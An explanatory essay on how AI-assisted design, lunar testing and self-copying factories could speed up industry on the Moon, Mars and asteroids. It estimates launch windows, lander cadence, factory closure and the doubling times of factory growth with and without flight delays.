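Having more designs to choose from helps if they differ from one another. If each of 20 designs has an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 88%. If there is an even chance that all 20 share a fatal assumption, that chance cannot exceed 50%. Trammell warns that copies of an AI model have highly correlated biases, so 20 designs from one model may well share a mistake. A company could ask for designs that each assume different ground conditions.

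A mission could carry 20 test tools instead of 20 complete diggers. At 50 kilograms each, the tools would weigh a tonne in all, a twentieth as much as one 20-tonne digger, and one arm could try them all in the same soil.

### Machines with wide tolerance

Engineers can also save test rounds by building one machine that works over a wide range of conditions. If they don't know whether soil will resist a digger with one unit of force or ten, they can fit a low gear that lets the same motor deliver ten times the force at a tenth of the speed. In the worst case the digger is slow, and the company can make up the lost output with more diggers.

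The machine also needs enough grip. A ten-tonne digger weighs about 37,000 newtons on Mars. If its wheels can push with half that force, it has roughly 18,500 newtons for digging. On Bennu the digger would weigh almost nothing, so no gear would help without an anchor that holds in unknown ground.

Tolerance takes up payload, and it covers only the range of conditions that the designers thought of. Ingenuity's team had planned up to five flights, and the helicopter made 72, but it crashed in January 2024 over smooth sand that gave its navigation camera too few features to follow.

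### A designer and a workshop on site

A company could avoid waiting for new parts from Earth by sending a workshop with the machines. If a tool failed, an AI at the site would study the damage, change the design and make a new part. If each round took a week, including the test, there would be time for about 113 rounds in the 26 months between launch windows, instead of one.

Astronauts have already made simple use of 3D printing in space. In December 2014, NASA sent the design of a ratchet wrench to the International Space Station, where a 3D printer made it from plastic in about four hours. A European printer made its first metal parts there in 2024. Both printers worked inside the station with material from Earth, and people on the ground designed the parts.

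A workshop on Mars would have to print or cut metal parts, harden and grind them, measure them and check them for hidden cracks. Robots would have to remove the broken part and fit the new one. The AI would need computers, power and failed parts to examine, so the machines should be easy to take apart.

| Part | What a small workshop could do | What must come from Earth at first |
|---|---|---|
| Frames, brackets and digging teeth | Make them | Metal plate, wire or powder |
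| Gears and shafts | Make them, if it can harden and grind steel | Suitable steel |
| Ball bearings | Replace some with plain metal sleeves | Precision bearings |
| Motors | Make housings and rewind coils | Magnets and insulated wire |
| Seals and lubricants | Cut simple gaskets | Rubber, grease and oil |
| Chips and camera sensors | Fit replacements | The components themselves |

The parts the workshop could not make are mostly small and light. Making chips requires extremely clean rooms and hundreds of steps, but a few kilograms of spares could last for years. The company could keep a varied stock of small components and make the heavy parts around them. AI would be useful for this because the best design would depend on which components were left. If dust destroyed a digger's main bearing, the workshop could not make a better ball bearing, but it could fit a wide metal sleeve and a dust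 cover, and the digger could run more slowly.

The workshop would have to work the first time, but its job would be easier than the digger's. Its builders could seal it, control its temperature and air, and supply it with tested metal. On Mars it would also have gravity to settle powder and chips, which an asteroid workshop would lack. Engineers could test nearly all of it on Earth. They should still send two sets of the essential tools, because if the only laser broke, the workshop could not print the bracket needed to repair it.

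## The Moon as a place to test quickly

On 8 February 2026, Elon Musk gave a "self-growing city" on the Moon priority over Mars, 13 months after calling the Moon a distraction, as Schneid (2026) notes in *Elon Musk Postpones Mars Plans in Favor of Building “Moon City”*. He argued that the Moon would allow faster iteration because ships could launch every 10 days and arrive in two days, while launches to Mars are possible only every 26 months and the trip takes six months. Musk thought a lunar city might take less than 10 years and a Martian one more than 20. SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon* (2026) gives a fuller text of his statement, which says SpaceX would start on a Martian city in about five to seven years.

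*Musk's Moon mania* (The Space Review, 2026) points out that the Moon has always been quicker to reach than Mars, and that SpaceX used to overlook this. The company's new plan for lunar factories that build AI satellites may have mattered more than travel time in its shift toward the Moon. Musk's argument about speed is still worth checking, because a machine improved on the Moon might need fewer rounds of testing on Mars.

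### Every ten days, in two days

The ten-day figure applies to a ship that refuels in low Earth orbit. It can leave without using much extra propellant only if the Moon will be crossing the plane of its orbit when it arrives. The Moon moves about 13 degrees a day round Earth, while Earth's equatorial bulge turns the orbit's plane 5 to 7 degrees a day the other way, so the Moon crosses that plane every nine or ten days. A smaller craft that needs no refuelling can leave on most days, because Earth's rotation brings the launch pad into line with a suitable orbital plane.

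The half-ellipse transfer from low Earth orbit to the Moon takes five days. A ship that leaves about 0.1 km/s faster arrives in two, but must then slow down by about 0.4 km/s more to land. With Starship's engines, the extra propellant would raise the starting mass by about 13%. Apollo crews took about three days to reach lunar orbit.

Cargo can go much more slowly. In January 2025 one rocket launched two landers, one built by the Texas company Firefly and the other by the Japanese company ispace. Firefly's lander touched down after 46 days, most of which it spent in orbit round Earth and then the Moon. The ispace lander took 141 days because it followed a long loop that used the Sun's gravity to reduce the fuel it needed.

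Sunlight limits the schedule more than flight time does. Most of today's small landers run on solar power and last at most one period of lunar daylight, about 14 Earth days, before the night freezes them, according to the Moon-exploration site jatan.space. They need to land soon after sunrise to have time to work, and the Sun rises at a given place on the Moon only every 29.5 days.

Landing near a pole can be harder still. China's Chang'e-7, bound for the rim of Shackleton Crater near the south pole, was already on its launch pad in August 2026 when a storm approached. Jack C. (2026), in *Chang’e 7 Moon Mission Delayed by One Month*, explains that suitable paths to the Moon open about once a month, for around a week. The craft must then circle the Moon for about 90 days to inspect the site, and the light there is good enough for landing in only about seven months of the year. Wattles and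 McCarthy report in *China postpones launch of unprecedented water-hunting moon mission amid space race* that a Thai partner expects the next attempt in spring or midsummer 2027. Officials gave no precise reason for the postponement. If the storm caused it, a few days of bad weather delayed the mission by at least seven months.

An established site could avoid most of these limits. Radio beacons would guide landers down in the dark, and a power supply on the ground would keep machines warm at night. Ships could then land whenever their orbits allowed.

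### The record of repeat landings

Lunar landing attempts have followed one another far more slowly than Musk's figures would suggest. The table lists the attempts of organisations that have made more than one or are about to. Dates after November 2026 are targets.

| Organisation | Attempts | Time between attempts |
|---|---|---|
| ispace | April 2023 and June 2025 (both crashed) | 25 months |
| Intuitive Machines | February 2024 and March 2025 (both tipped over), early 2027 | 12 months, then about 2 years |
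| Astrobotic | January 2024 (never reached the Moon), late 2026 or 2027 | About 3 years |
| Firefly | March 2025 (success), 2027 | At least 22 months |
| China (Chang'e-3 to 7) | December 2013, January 2019, December 2020 and June 2024 (all successes), 2027 | 61, 23 and 42 months, then about 3 years |

The two ispace attempts were 772 days apart, eight days less than the average time between Mars windows. The five completed gaps in the table average 33 months, so these organisations would have lost little if the Moon had been reachable only as often as Mars. The Chinese gaps were partly deliberate, since each mission had a new purpose, but ispace and Intuitive Machines were trying to land again after a failure.

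The company ispace quickly found out why its first lunar lander had crashed. As the lander crossed a crater's rim, the ground dropped away, and the software rejected the correct height reading as an error. The lander hovered about five kilometres up until it ran out of fuel. The company published this explanation a month after the crash but needed two more years to try again. Its second lander also crashed because of a height measurement problem, as its laser rangefinder delivered readings too late.

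Engineers tested lunar landers much faster in the 1960s. Between May 1965 and February 1966, the Soviet Union sent five landers to the Moon. The first four failed, and the fifth, Luna 9, made the first soft landing. The United States launched seven Surveyor landers in 19 months, and five succeeded. Both countries did this without AI, and both had enough money to build the next craft before they knew how the last one would perform.

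### Too few landers

Companies in NASA's commercial delivery programme have each been building about one lander a year, according to The Space Review's *The Moonbase moment*. NASA wants nine landings in 2027 and ten in 2028, up from two in 2025. Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026) lists only four commercial landers for 2027, plus Astrobotic's Griffin-1 if it misses its late-2026 target. The Planetary Society's *CLPS* already lists Griffin-1 under 2027.

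Lander testing and rocket failures can both delay a lunar mission. Griffin-1's launch had already slipped from the end of 2025 to July 2026, as *SpaceX Falcon Heavy launch of private Griffin moon lander delayed to 2026* reports. Engineers then spent July to mid-October shaking, heating and cooling the lander before sending it back to the factory for final assembly. Blue Origin's New Glenn exploded in May 2026 and held up all of the company's Moon missions for NASA, according to jatan.space's *Moon Monday #287*. Still, a lunar mission that misses its launch date by a month can often leave about a month late, whereas a Mars mission may lose two years.

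Money also limits the pace. NASA recently ordered four more deliveries for a total of $590 million, or about $148 million each. The companies will use updated versions of landers that have already flown, and NASA calls the result a "proving ground" where it can "learn, iterate, and improve". At that price, a landing every lunar day for 26 months would cost about $3.8 billion, less than the cost of sending two of the 20-tonne loads to Mars at SpaceX's advertised rate. But the landers are small. Griffin-1 carries a little over 455 kg, enough for a digging arm and several tools but not for a full-sized mining machine.

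Larger tests would have to wait for Starship. Robert Zubrin, the Mars settlement advocate, calculates that a Starship carrying 100 tonnes of cargo would need eight tanker loads of propellant for a one-way trip to the Moon. A trip to Mars would need only four, because the atmosphere there does most of the braking. At the target rate of one refill every six days, eight refills would take 48 days, so a ship could use only every fifth launch window.

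If AI made design and manufacture fast, lander production would probably stop being the main limit. Companies would then wait for rockets, tankers and lunar sunrise, and the length of the test itself would matter more. They could shorten the waits for rockets and tankers by building more rockets and launch pads on Earth, where they can work every day.

### What a lunar test can teach

A test result from the Moon is useful elsewhere only if the conditions that determined it are similar there. The first table compares the Moon with Mars and with Bennu, the asteroid that NASA sampled.

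| Condition | Moon | Mars | Bennu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity (Earth = 1) | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.000008 |
| Atmosphere | Practically none | Thin carbon dioxide | None |
| Useful chemistry | Oxygen bound in rock; ice in dark polar craters | Carbon dioxide in the air; widespread ice | Clays that contain water; carbon compounds |
| Length of day | 29.5 Earth days | 24 hours 40 minutes | 4.3 hours |

The second table estimates how well lunar experience with each kind of work would carry over.

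| Work | From the Moon to Mars | From the Moon to a small asteroid |
|---|---|---|
| Excavation | Partly, because the soils differ | Poorly, because diggers on the Moon can rely on their weight |
| Keeping out dust | Well for seals and bearings, though Martian wind also spreads dust | Partly, because loose grains settle very slowly |
| Working in vacuum | Partly, because thin air changes cooling and electrical sparking | Well |
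| Surviving heat and cold | Poorly, because lunar days are so long | Poorly, for the same reason |
| Power | Well for reactors, less well for solar panels | Well for reactors and panels, though nights are short |
| Autonomy | Well for detecting faults and planning work | Partly, because moving around is very different |
| Repair | Well | Partly, because every loose part can drift away |

The best reason to test a digger on the Moon is that no laboratory on Earth can reproduce weak gravity for weeks. Aircraft in a steep dive can imitate lunar or Martian gravity for less than a minute at a time, and a lightened machine on Earth still drives over sand that Earth's gravity has made firmer. Mars's gravity lies between the Moon's and Earth's, so engineers who test on the Moon and Earth can check their simulations above and below Martian gravity. A ten-tonne digger weighs about 16,000 newtons on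 the Moon and 37,000 on Mars, so if it has enough grip on the Moon, it should have enough on Mars in similar ground.

The Apollo programme shows how useful a second try can be. In 1971 the Apollo 15 crew could drill only about half as deep as planned, because cuttings packed round the joints between the drill's tubes. Engineers redesigned the tubes, and the drill worked on Apollo 16 nine months later. The designers of InSight's mole on Mars did not get a second try. However, a lunar test might not have prevented the mole's failure. The mole failed in a crust, and it could have dug well in loose lunar regolith, giving its designers false confidence.

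The Moon is also a good place to test how well robots work on their own. Operators could delay each picture and command to imitate the 28-minute round trip of a signal to Mars. If the robot got into trouble, they could remove the added delay and take control with a lag of a few seconds, so the company would learn from the mistake without losing the robot.

### The case for testing on Earth

Mars-first advocates reply that engineers can test most Mars equipment better and far more cheaply on Earth. The Mars Society, which Zubrin founded, has held practice missions in the Canadian Arctic and the Utah desert for more than 20 years. Crews there can test vehicles, tools and working routines, and can get missing parts from town.

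The case against using the Moon to test equipment for Mars is strongest for chemistry. Zubrin's reply to Musk, *Musk Is Enticed by the Lunar Siren* (Quillette, 2026), is mainly about where people should settle, but the differences it lists also limit what engineers can learn from a lunar test. A factory on Mars can make oxygen from water and carbon dioxide at room temperature. On the Moon, away from the polar ice, it must extract oxygen from rock at very high temperatures. Zubrin writes that the Moon has no carbon or nitrogen. This slightly overstates the case, because a NASA probe that hit a polar crater in 2009 threw up some carbon dioxide and ammonia. Even so, engineers would learn little about a Martian oxygen plant from a lunar one. They can test the Martian kind in a sealed tank of carbon dioxide on Earth and change it the same afternoon.

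Earth is also better for testing heat and cold. A machine on Mars goes through 669 days and nights in a Martian year, and the same number on the Moon would take 54 years. A chamber on Earth can run through these cycles much faster. Griffin-1's engineers repeatedly heated it to 75 °C and cooled it to −100 °C over about two weeks. Heat shields and parachutes need air, so a lunar landing can't test them. Rockets can instead carry them high into Earth's atmosphere, where the air is as thin as on Mars.

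NASA's plans suggest that some hardware can be used on both the Moon and Mars, although the essay *The Moon is Not Enough* argues that NASA would have to develop everything again for Mars because there is "virtually no technological overlap". In late 2028, NASA hopes to send a nuclear-powered rover called PROMISE to the Moon for an 18-month mission, during which it is to drill about a metre down. JPL will build it partly from spare parts and test models of the Mars rovers Curiosity and Perseverance, according to Jspace News. If hardware designed for Mars can work on the Moon, some lunar hardware should also work on Mars.

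It is probably best to test each part on Earth first, then use the Moon only for tests that need weak gravity or months in real dust. A company would gain little by flying a gearbox to the Moon to find an oil leak that a test on Earth could find. Neither kind of test would reveal the properties of the Martian ground, which only a scout on Mars could measure.

### Asteroids need a different rehearsal

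Tests on the Moon can't show how a machine will behave on a small asteroid such as Bennu, because everything weighs about 20,000 times as much on the Moon. A lunar digger relies on gravity to stay on the ground and to drop gravel into a bin. On Bennu the digger would have almost no weight and the gravel might take minutes to fall, so a machine that passed every lunar test could fail at once.

Earth orbit is a better place to rehearse this, and ships can reach it at almost any time. A falling capsule on Earth gives only a few seconds of near-weightlessness, but a satellite gives months. The satellite could also imitate Bennu's slight gravity by spinning. A box of gravel one metre from the axis would need to turn only once every 12 minutes. The imitation would be imperfect because even grains moving a few millimetres a second would follow strongly curved paths in such a small rotating box.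 This setup would therefore suit tests of anchors and slow grippers better than tests of digging. Engineers would also have to guess what kind of gravel to use.

### Lunar rounds between two Mars windows

The table shows how many improved machines a company could test on the Moon in the 26 months between Mars windows, if it designed each one using the results from the one before. The last three rows assume a three-day flight and a landing at sunrise at the same site. In the half-year test, the machine must survive the lunar nights.

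| Pace | Time between tests | Improved machines in 26 months |
|---|---|---|
| ispace's record | 25 months | 1 |
| Intuitive Machines' shortest gap | 12 months | 2 |
| Half-year test, redesign and building in 12 days | 7 lunar days | 3 |
| Two-week test, redesign and building in 3 months | 4 lunar days | 6 |
| Two-week test, redesign and building in 12 days | 1 lunar day | 26 |

Very fast engineering helps far more on the Moon than on Mars. Cutting redesign and building from three months to 12 days lets a company complete four times as many rounds of design and testing on the Moon, but it does not bring the next Mars launch forward. The gain is smaller when each test must be long, as with a bearing that has to survive half a year of dust.

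Repeated tests on the Moon could eliminate jammed drills, worn seals, overheated motors, wheels that dig themselves in, software that stops too readily and repairs that a robot can't quite finish. Failures caused by Martian crust, salts or air would still have to be fixed on Mars. Suppose a new digger has five serious faults, each of which appears only after engineers fix the one before, and the first three would also appear on the Moon. Fixing all five on Mars would take five extra launch windows, or almost 11 years. If engineers fixed the first three on the Moon, they would need only two extra windows, or a little over four years.

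The three lunar rounds would take about three months at the fastest pace in the table, and a company could finish them while it waited for its first Mars window. At one attempt a year, they would take three years, and the company would still save more than three years. At ispace's pace, they would take over six years, almost as long as the three Mars windows they replaced.

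## Growth once factories copy themselves off-world

Testing a machine on the Moon can spare a company the wait for another Mars launch window, but every improved machine still has to come from Earth. If machines on the Moon or Mars could make more machines from local material, industry there could grow between launch windows, because each new factory would help build the next.

### The hundred-tonne seed

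In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group designed a lunar factory that could copy itself. The mathematician John von Neumann had already found a way round the objection that no machine can do this because it would need a full description of itself, including a description of the description, and so on without end. His imaginary machine follows a tape of instructions to build a second machine, then copies the tape without interpreting it. Unlike a lunar factory, which has to start with regolith, von Neumann's machine can pick from a supply of finished parts, as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) points out.

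The group's seed factory, the first set of machines from which the rest would grow, would weigh 100 tonnes. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe how robots would level a site, melt the regolith into a floor of basalt slabs and put up a roof of solar cells. Under the roof, one department would extract elements from regolith, another would turn them into parts, and a third would assemble the parts. After a year of setting up, the factory would be a disc 120 metres across that could make 100 tonnes of its own components a year.

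The hundred-tonne mass and the one-year copying time were both trial values. A hundred tonnes was very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, and some equipment could hardly be smaller. The smallest practical plant for dissolving minerals in acid, for example, weighs about a tonne. The group chose the copying time on similar grounds, so the design does not prove that a factory could copy itself that fast.

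The number of factories can double in less time than one factory takes to copy itself. If each factory spends a year building its own copy, the number doubles every year. If N factories build one copy together, they finish it in 1/N of a year, and the new factory starts helping at once. The number then grows 2.72-fold a year and doubles every 8.3 months. Ten years after landing, output would be about 1 million tonnes a year instead of 50,000.

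### The last few per cent

Closure is the share of its own mass that a factory can make locally. Freitas and Zachary cite studies that found closure of 90 to 96% achievable for space factories that make other goods. The remaining 4 to 10%, called "vitamin parts", would come from Earth and might include chips, ball bearings and precision instruments. The National Space Society describes a factory design that would produce 100,000 tonnes of solar power satellite parts a year, of which about 4,400 tonnes would come from Earth.

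Full closure is much harder, partly because some elements are rare in lunar soil. The NASA design uses 18 elements, and the factory would have to process 45 kg of soil per kilogram of machinery to get enough of each. If it used the 84 elements that American industry consumed in the 1970s, it would have to process almost 3,000 kg. In either case, 2 to 14 kg would be enough for more than 90% closure.

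The list of machines a factory needs can also keep growing. A factory that can't make bearings needs a grinder, whose parts may require further machines. Freitas and Zachary point out that the list ends only if each part requires, on average, less than one new part. Earth's industry as a whole evidently meets this condition, but in 1981 nobody knew how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

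Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, propose starting with a lunar factory too small to copy itself. The first set of machines weighs 7.7 tonnes, about 5% of which is electronics. It makes a cruder second generation, which is 2.5 times as heavy because the local alloys are poor. Later generations improve, and the share of electronics they make on the Moon rises from 90% in the third to 100% in the sixth. In the model, Earth sends 12 to 41 tonnes in total over about 20 years. By then the industry weighs between 156 and 40,000 tonnes, depending mainly on how fast it can make parts.

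The results of that spreadsheet model depend heavily on some of its inputs. At the speed of the 3D printers on sale when the team wrote, each generation of machines might take ten years to build the next. If the machines had sunlight for 40% of the time instead of 70%, the industry would end up less than a tenth as large. The model leaves out the costs of developing the machines and operating them from Earth. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) recommends staffing a lunar outpost during the early stages, and estimates that the outpost and the hardware development would together cost less than 30% of the civil space budgets of the space station's partner nations.

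Chips are probably the last thing such an industry would be able to make, because they need heavy, complex equipment. In the comments on *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, a reader suggested that chip production could limit growth even on Earth. The author doubted this because chip plants are a small share of all industrial equipment. Chipmaking equipment would be a much larger share of a 100-tonne factory.

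### Doubling times from Earth and elsewhere

Most estimates of how fast an automated industry could double are for Earth. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) compares the yearly output of American manufacturing with the value of its equipment, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. Working around the clock under better management might reduce that to one year, although an appendix also gives "a few years". Much later, doubling might take only days or weeks. The evidence for this is that rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days.

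*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow, using government tables of what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. With 2017 production methods, such an economy could double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. Without fossil fuels, doubling would take closer to two years. That slower figure is the better guide for Mars, which has no known coal or oil and almost no oxygen to burn them in.

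Better use of existing methods might cut the doubling time to between four and eight months, according to *The AI industrial explosion part 3*. Some of the gain would come from methods used as far back as 1947, which need more workers but less machinery. Metzger and colleagues also start with old-fashioned machines, but they choose them because a small factory can make them. In a comment on part 3, an engineer estimates a doubling time of five weeks for an economy in which everything is built at a fifth of normal size.

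*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how machines could dismantle Mercury and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors, whose power would speed up the digging. The study allows five years to turn each load of rock into collectors and put them in orbit. The swarm would double faster than that, because in five years one square kilometre of collectors could launch enough rock to make over 600 square kilometres more. Mercury would be gone after 31 years, and the last collectors would be in place five years later. By then the swarm would have doubled about 55 times from its first square kilometre, once every eight months on average.

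| Source | Doubling time | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas and Zachary | 8 to 12 months, from a trial value | Moon |
| Metzger and colleagues | About 8 months once established (an assumed tripling every year) | Moon and asteroid belt |
| Armstrong and Sandberg | About 8 months, calculated from their result | Mercury |
| Forethought | About a year at first, perhaps days or weeks later | Earth |
| Binder | One to two years | Earth |
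| *The AI industrial explosion part 3* | Four to eight months | Earth |

The off-world growth figures look no slower than those for Earth, but they depend on assumptions about machines that nobody has built. Binder's figures are based on real industrial data from Earth, which has air, water, roads and existing mines. None of these studies calculates how flights between worlds would slow such growth, so the examples below are illustrative calculations rather than published forecasts.

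### Growth on one world

A factory that expands on site has to wait for a launch window and a flight only once. Suppose a million-tonne colony grows by 14 orders of magnitude, to almost a third of the mass of Mercury. That takes about 46 doublings, or less than four years at one doubling a month. An 8.5-month flight beforehand adds less than a fifth to that time. At one doubling a year, growth takes about 46 years and the flight adds less than 2%.

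The delay could still decide a race between companies. If industry doubles every month, a company that misses a Mars window falls almost 26 doublings behind a rival that caught it, so the rival's industry is about 50 million times larger. The company stays far behind until the rival runs out of room to grow.

Self-copying factories could run out of room on the Moon fairly soon. If every 100 tonnes of factory takes up a disc 120 metres across, as in the NASA design, factories would cover the whole Moon after 32 doublings. Growth may slow earlier because factories packed side by side can block each other, leaving only those at the edge with room to expand. Freitas and Zachary think that good transport routes through the site could prevent this.

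A small asteroid runs out of rock much sooner. Kamoʻoalewa, if it is 25 metres wide and as dense as ordinary rock, weighs about 22,000 tonnes. A factory that needed 45 kg of its rock per kilogram of machinery could make only about five 100-tonne copies, and any further growth would have to happen elsewhere.

### When every copy has to fly

Flights slow growth most if each new factory must travel to another body before it can work. Let M be the mass of working factories, and suppose each tonne makes b tonnes of new factory a year. If the new factories start work at once, M grows at the rate b and doubles every 0.693/b years. If each must first fly for a time T, the factories that start work today left when M was smaller:

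growth of M per year = b × M(t − T)

In steady growth, M is proportional to e^(λt), where λ is the growth rate with the delay. Putting this into the equation gives

λ = b × e^(−λT)

Multiplying both sides by T × e^(λT) gives

λT × e^(λT) = bT

Mathematicians write W(y) for the number x that makes x × e^x equal to y, and call W the Lambert function. So λT = W(bT), and

λ = W(bT) / T

*The AI industrial explosion part 3* uses the same kind of equation for factories on Earth that take time to build. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan provides a rough check of the formula. With their five-year delay and about 134 square kilometres of new collectors a year for each existing square kilometre, the formula gives a doubling time of 8.5 months, close to the eight-month average.

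The table uses a flight of 0.71 years, the length of a Hohmann transfer to Mars, and assumes ships can leave at any time.

| Doubling time without flights | Doubling time if every copy flies | Share of factory mass in flight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.4 years | 18% |
| 1 year | 1.4 years | 29% |
| 1 month | 4.1 months | 76% |
| 1 week | 2.5 months | 91% |
| 1 day | 1.5 months | 98% |

Flight time hardly slows an industry that takes years to double, but it is the main limit on one that could double in weeks. If an industry would double every month with instant flights, real flights would stretch that to 4.1 months. Making its factories four times as fast would cut the actual doubling time to 2.5 months. Keeping the original factories and shortening the flight to 90 days would cut it slightly more, to 2.4 months.

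Launch windows make the delay longer. The average wait for a Mars window is 13 months. If each copy also had to wait that long, the one-year doubling time would become 1.9 years and the one-month doubling time would become 7.4 months. An industry with many asteroids to choose from would usually wait less.

Building the ships could slow growth more than flying them. Metzger and colleagues would send a 72-tonne seed from the Moon to the asteroid belt in six ships, which together weigh 120 tonnes empty and burn about 1,400 tonnes of propellant. The lunar factories would therefore have to make 192 tonnes of hardware to deliver 72. If every copy needed that much and nobody reused the ships, a one-year doubling time would become 2.7 years, not counting the flight. A 15-month trip would raise it to 3.4 years.

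Few companies would send every copy away while there was still room at home. If a tenth of new factory mass left for other bodies, a one-month doubling time would lengthen to just 1.1 months. Each seed that reached a large asteroid could grow there without further flights.

### Four per cent from Earth

Even a factory on a large planet can depend on launch windows if it needs imported parts. Suppose a 100-tonne factory on Mars makes 96% of its own mass, imports the rest from Earth and doubles in mass every year. In the 780 days between windows, it grows to about 440 tonnes. That growth of 340 tonnes requires 14 tonnes of imported parts, which is less than one of SpaceX's 20-tonne loads.

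The amount then rises 4.4-fold from each window to the next. The second delivery must weigh 60 tonnes and the sixth about 22,000 tonnes, more than two-thirds of everything Turyshev's 1,000 settlers would need from Earth. Metzger and colleagues found the same pattern for the Moon, with imports growing exponentially if the industry there never became able to make its own chips.

If the Mars factory doubled every month, it would need about 200 million tonnes of parts for its first 780 days. That is 10 million loads, all of which would have to leave in one window. In practice the factory would run out of parts and stop growing. The limit is

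growth between windows = imported mass / (1 − closure)

A hundred landings bring 2,000 tonnes of parts, enough for 50,000 tonnes of growth at 96% closure. The factory would use up these parts in nine months, then wait almost 17 months for more. With the same number of landings in every window, it would add 50,000 tonnes per window however fast it could work, so its growth would no longer be exponential.

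Raising closure from 96% to 99.6% would let the same imports support ten times as much growth, or about three more doublings. At one doubling a month, the factory could grow for only about three more months, so closure would have to be full or extremely close to full for it to keep doubling until the next launch window. At one doubling a year, the extra doublings would take about three years, which might be enough time to build the first local chip plant.

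Closure also matters on the Moon, but launch windows are less of a limit there because ships could bring parts every week or two, so the factory would not have to stockpile two years' worth. A lunar industry that doubled every month would still soon need more imported parts than any fleet could carry.

### Faults that copy themselves

Sending designs is much easier than shipping parts. Freitas and Zachary estimate that a complete description of their seed factory would take 272 gigabits. The 100-megabit-per-second link that NASA wants from Mars could send that much in 45 minutes, and a similar link to Mars could deliver a new design just as quickly. Factories need not copy themselves exactly, so engineers on Earth could send improvements for each generation by radio. A robot that learned a skill at one site could pass it to robots everywhere.

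Fast copying also spreads mistakes before they are discovered. Suppose a bearing fails after a year of use. If the number of factories doubles every year, there are two with the bad bearing for every one old enough to show the fault. If the number doubles every month, the ratio is 4,096 to one.

Signal delay has almost no effect on this growth. During a 28-minute round trip between Earth and Mars, an industry that doubles monthly grows by about 0.04%. The two-week blackout around solar conjunction matters more, because the industry grows by 38% before anyone on Earth can send it a correction. With a doubling time of one day, it would grow 16,000-fold. Its own computers would need to be able to find a fault and stop production without permission from Earth.

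If every copy has to fly to its site, faulty factories keep arriving after the first one breaks down, like the diggers in the cargo stream. If the factories would double every month without the flights, three-quarters of their total mass is still in transit when the first one breaks down. A faulty chip from Earth would be worse for a factory on Mars, because every spare in a two-year stock might have the same fault.

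Testing each design at one site before using it elsewhere would greatly slow a fast-growing industry. If a bearing needs a year of testing, an industry that could double every month would miss 12 doublings while it waited. It would do better to keep growing with several bearing designs, so that no single fault could stop every factory.

### When the flight still matters

If every copy has to fly to a new site, the delay halves the growth rate when the factories would otherwise double in half the flight time, which is a little over four months for a 259-day flight. Industries that double once or twice a year would lose less than half their growth rate to flights of that length, and those with room to expand where they are would lose almost nothing. Ship speed would be the main limit on growth only for very fast factories on small, scattered bodies.

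Incomplete closure is a bigger problem for Mars, because it can stop growth even though the planet has plenty of room. A company could reduce the problem by designing machines that use few types of chip and by sending the first chip-making equipment early, even if the chips it made were large and slow.

The seed also has to work before it can double, and it is far more complicated than a digger. If the first three seeds each failed because of a problem that only a trial on Mars could reveal, the fourth would leave Earth at least 6.4 years after the first. At one doubling a month, growing by 14 orders of magnitude would then take less time than getting the seed to work.
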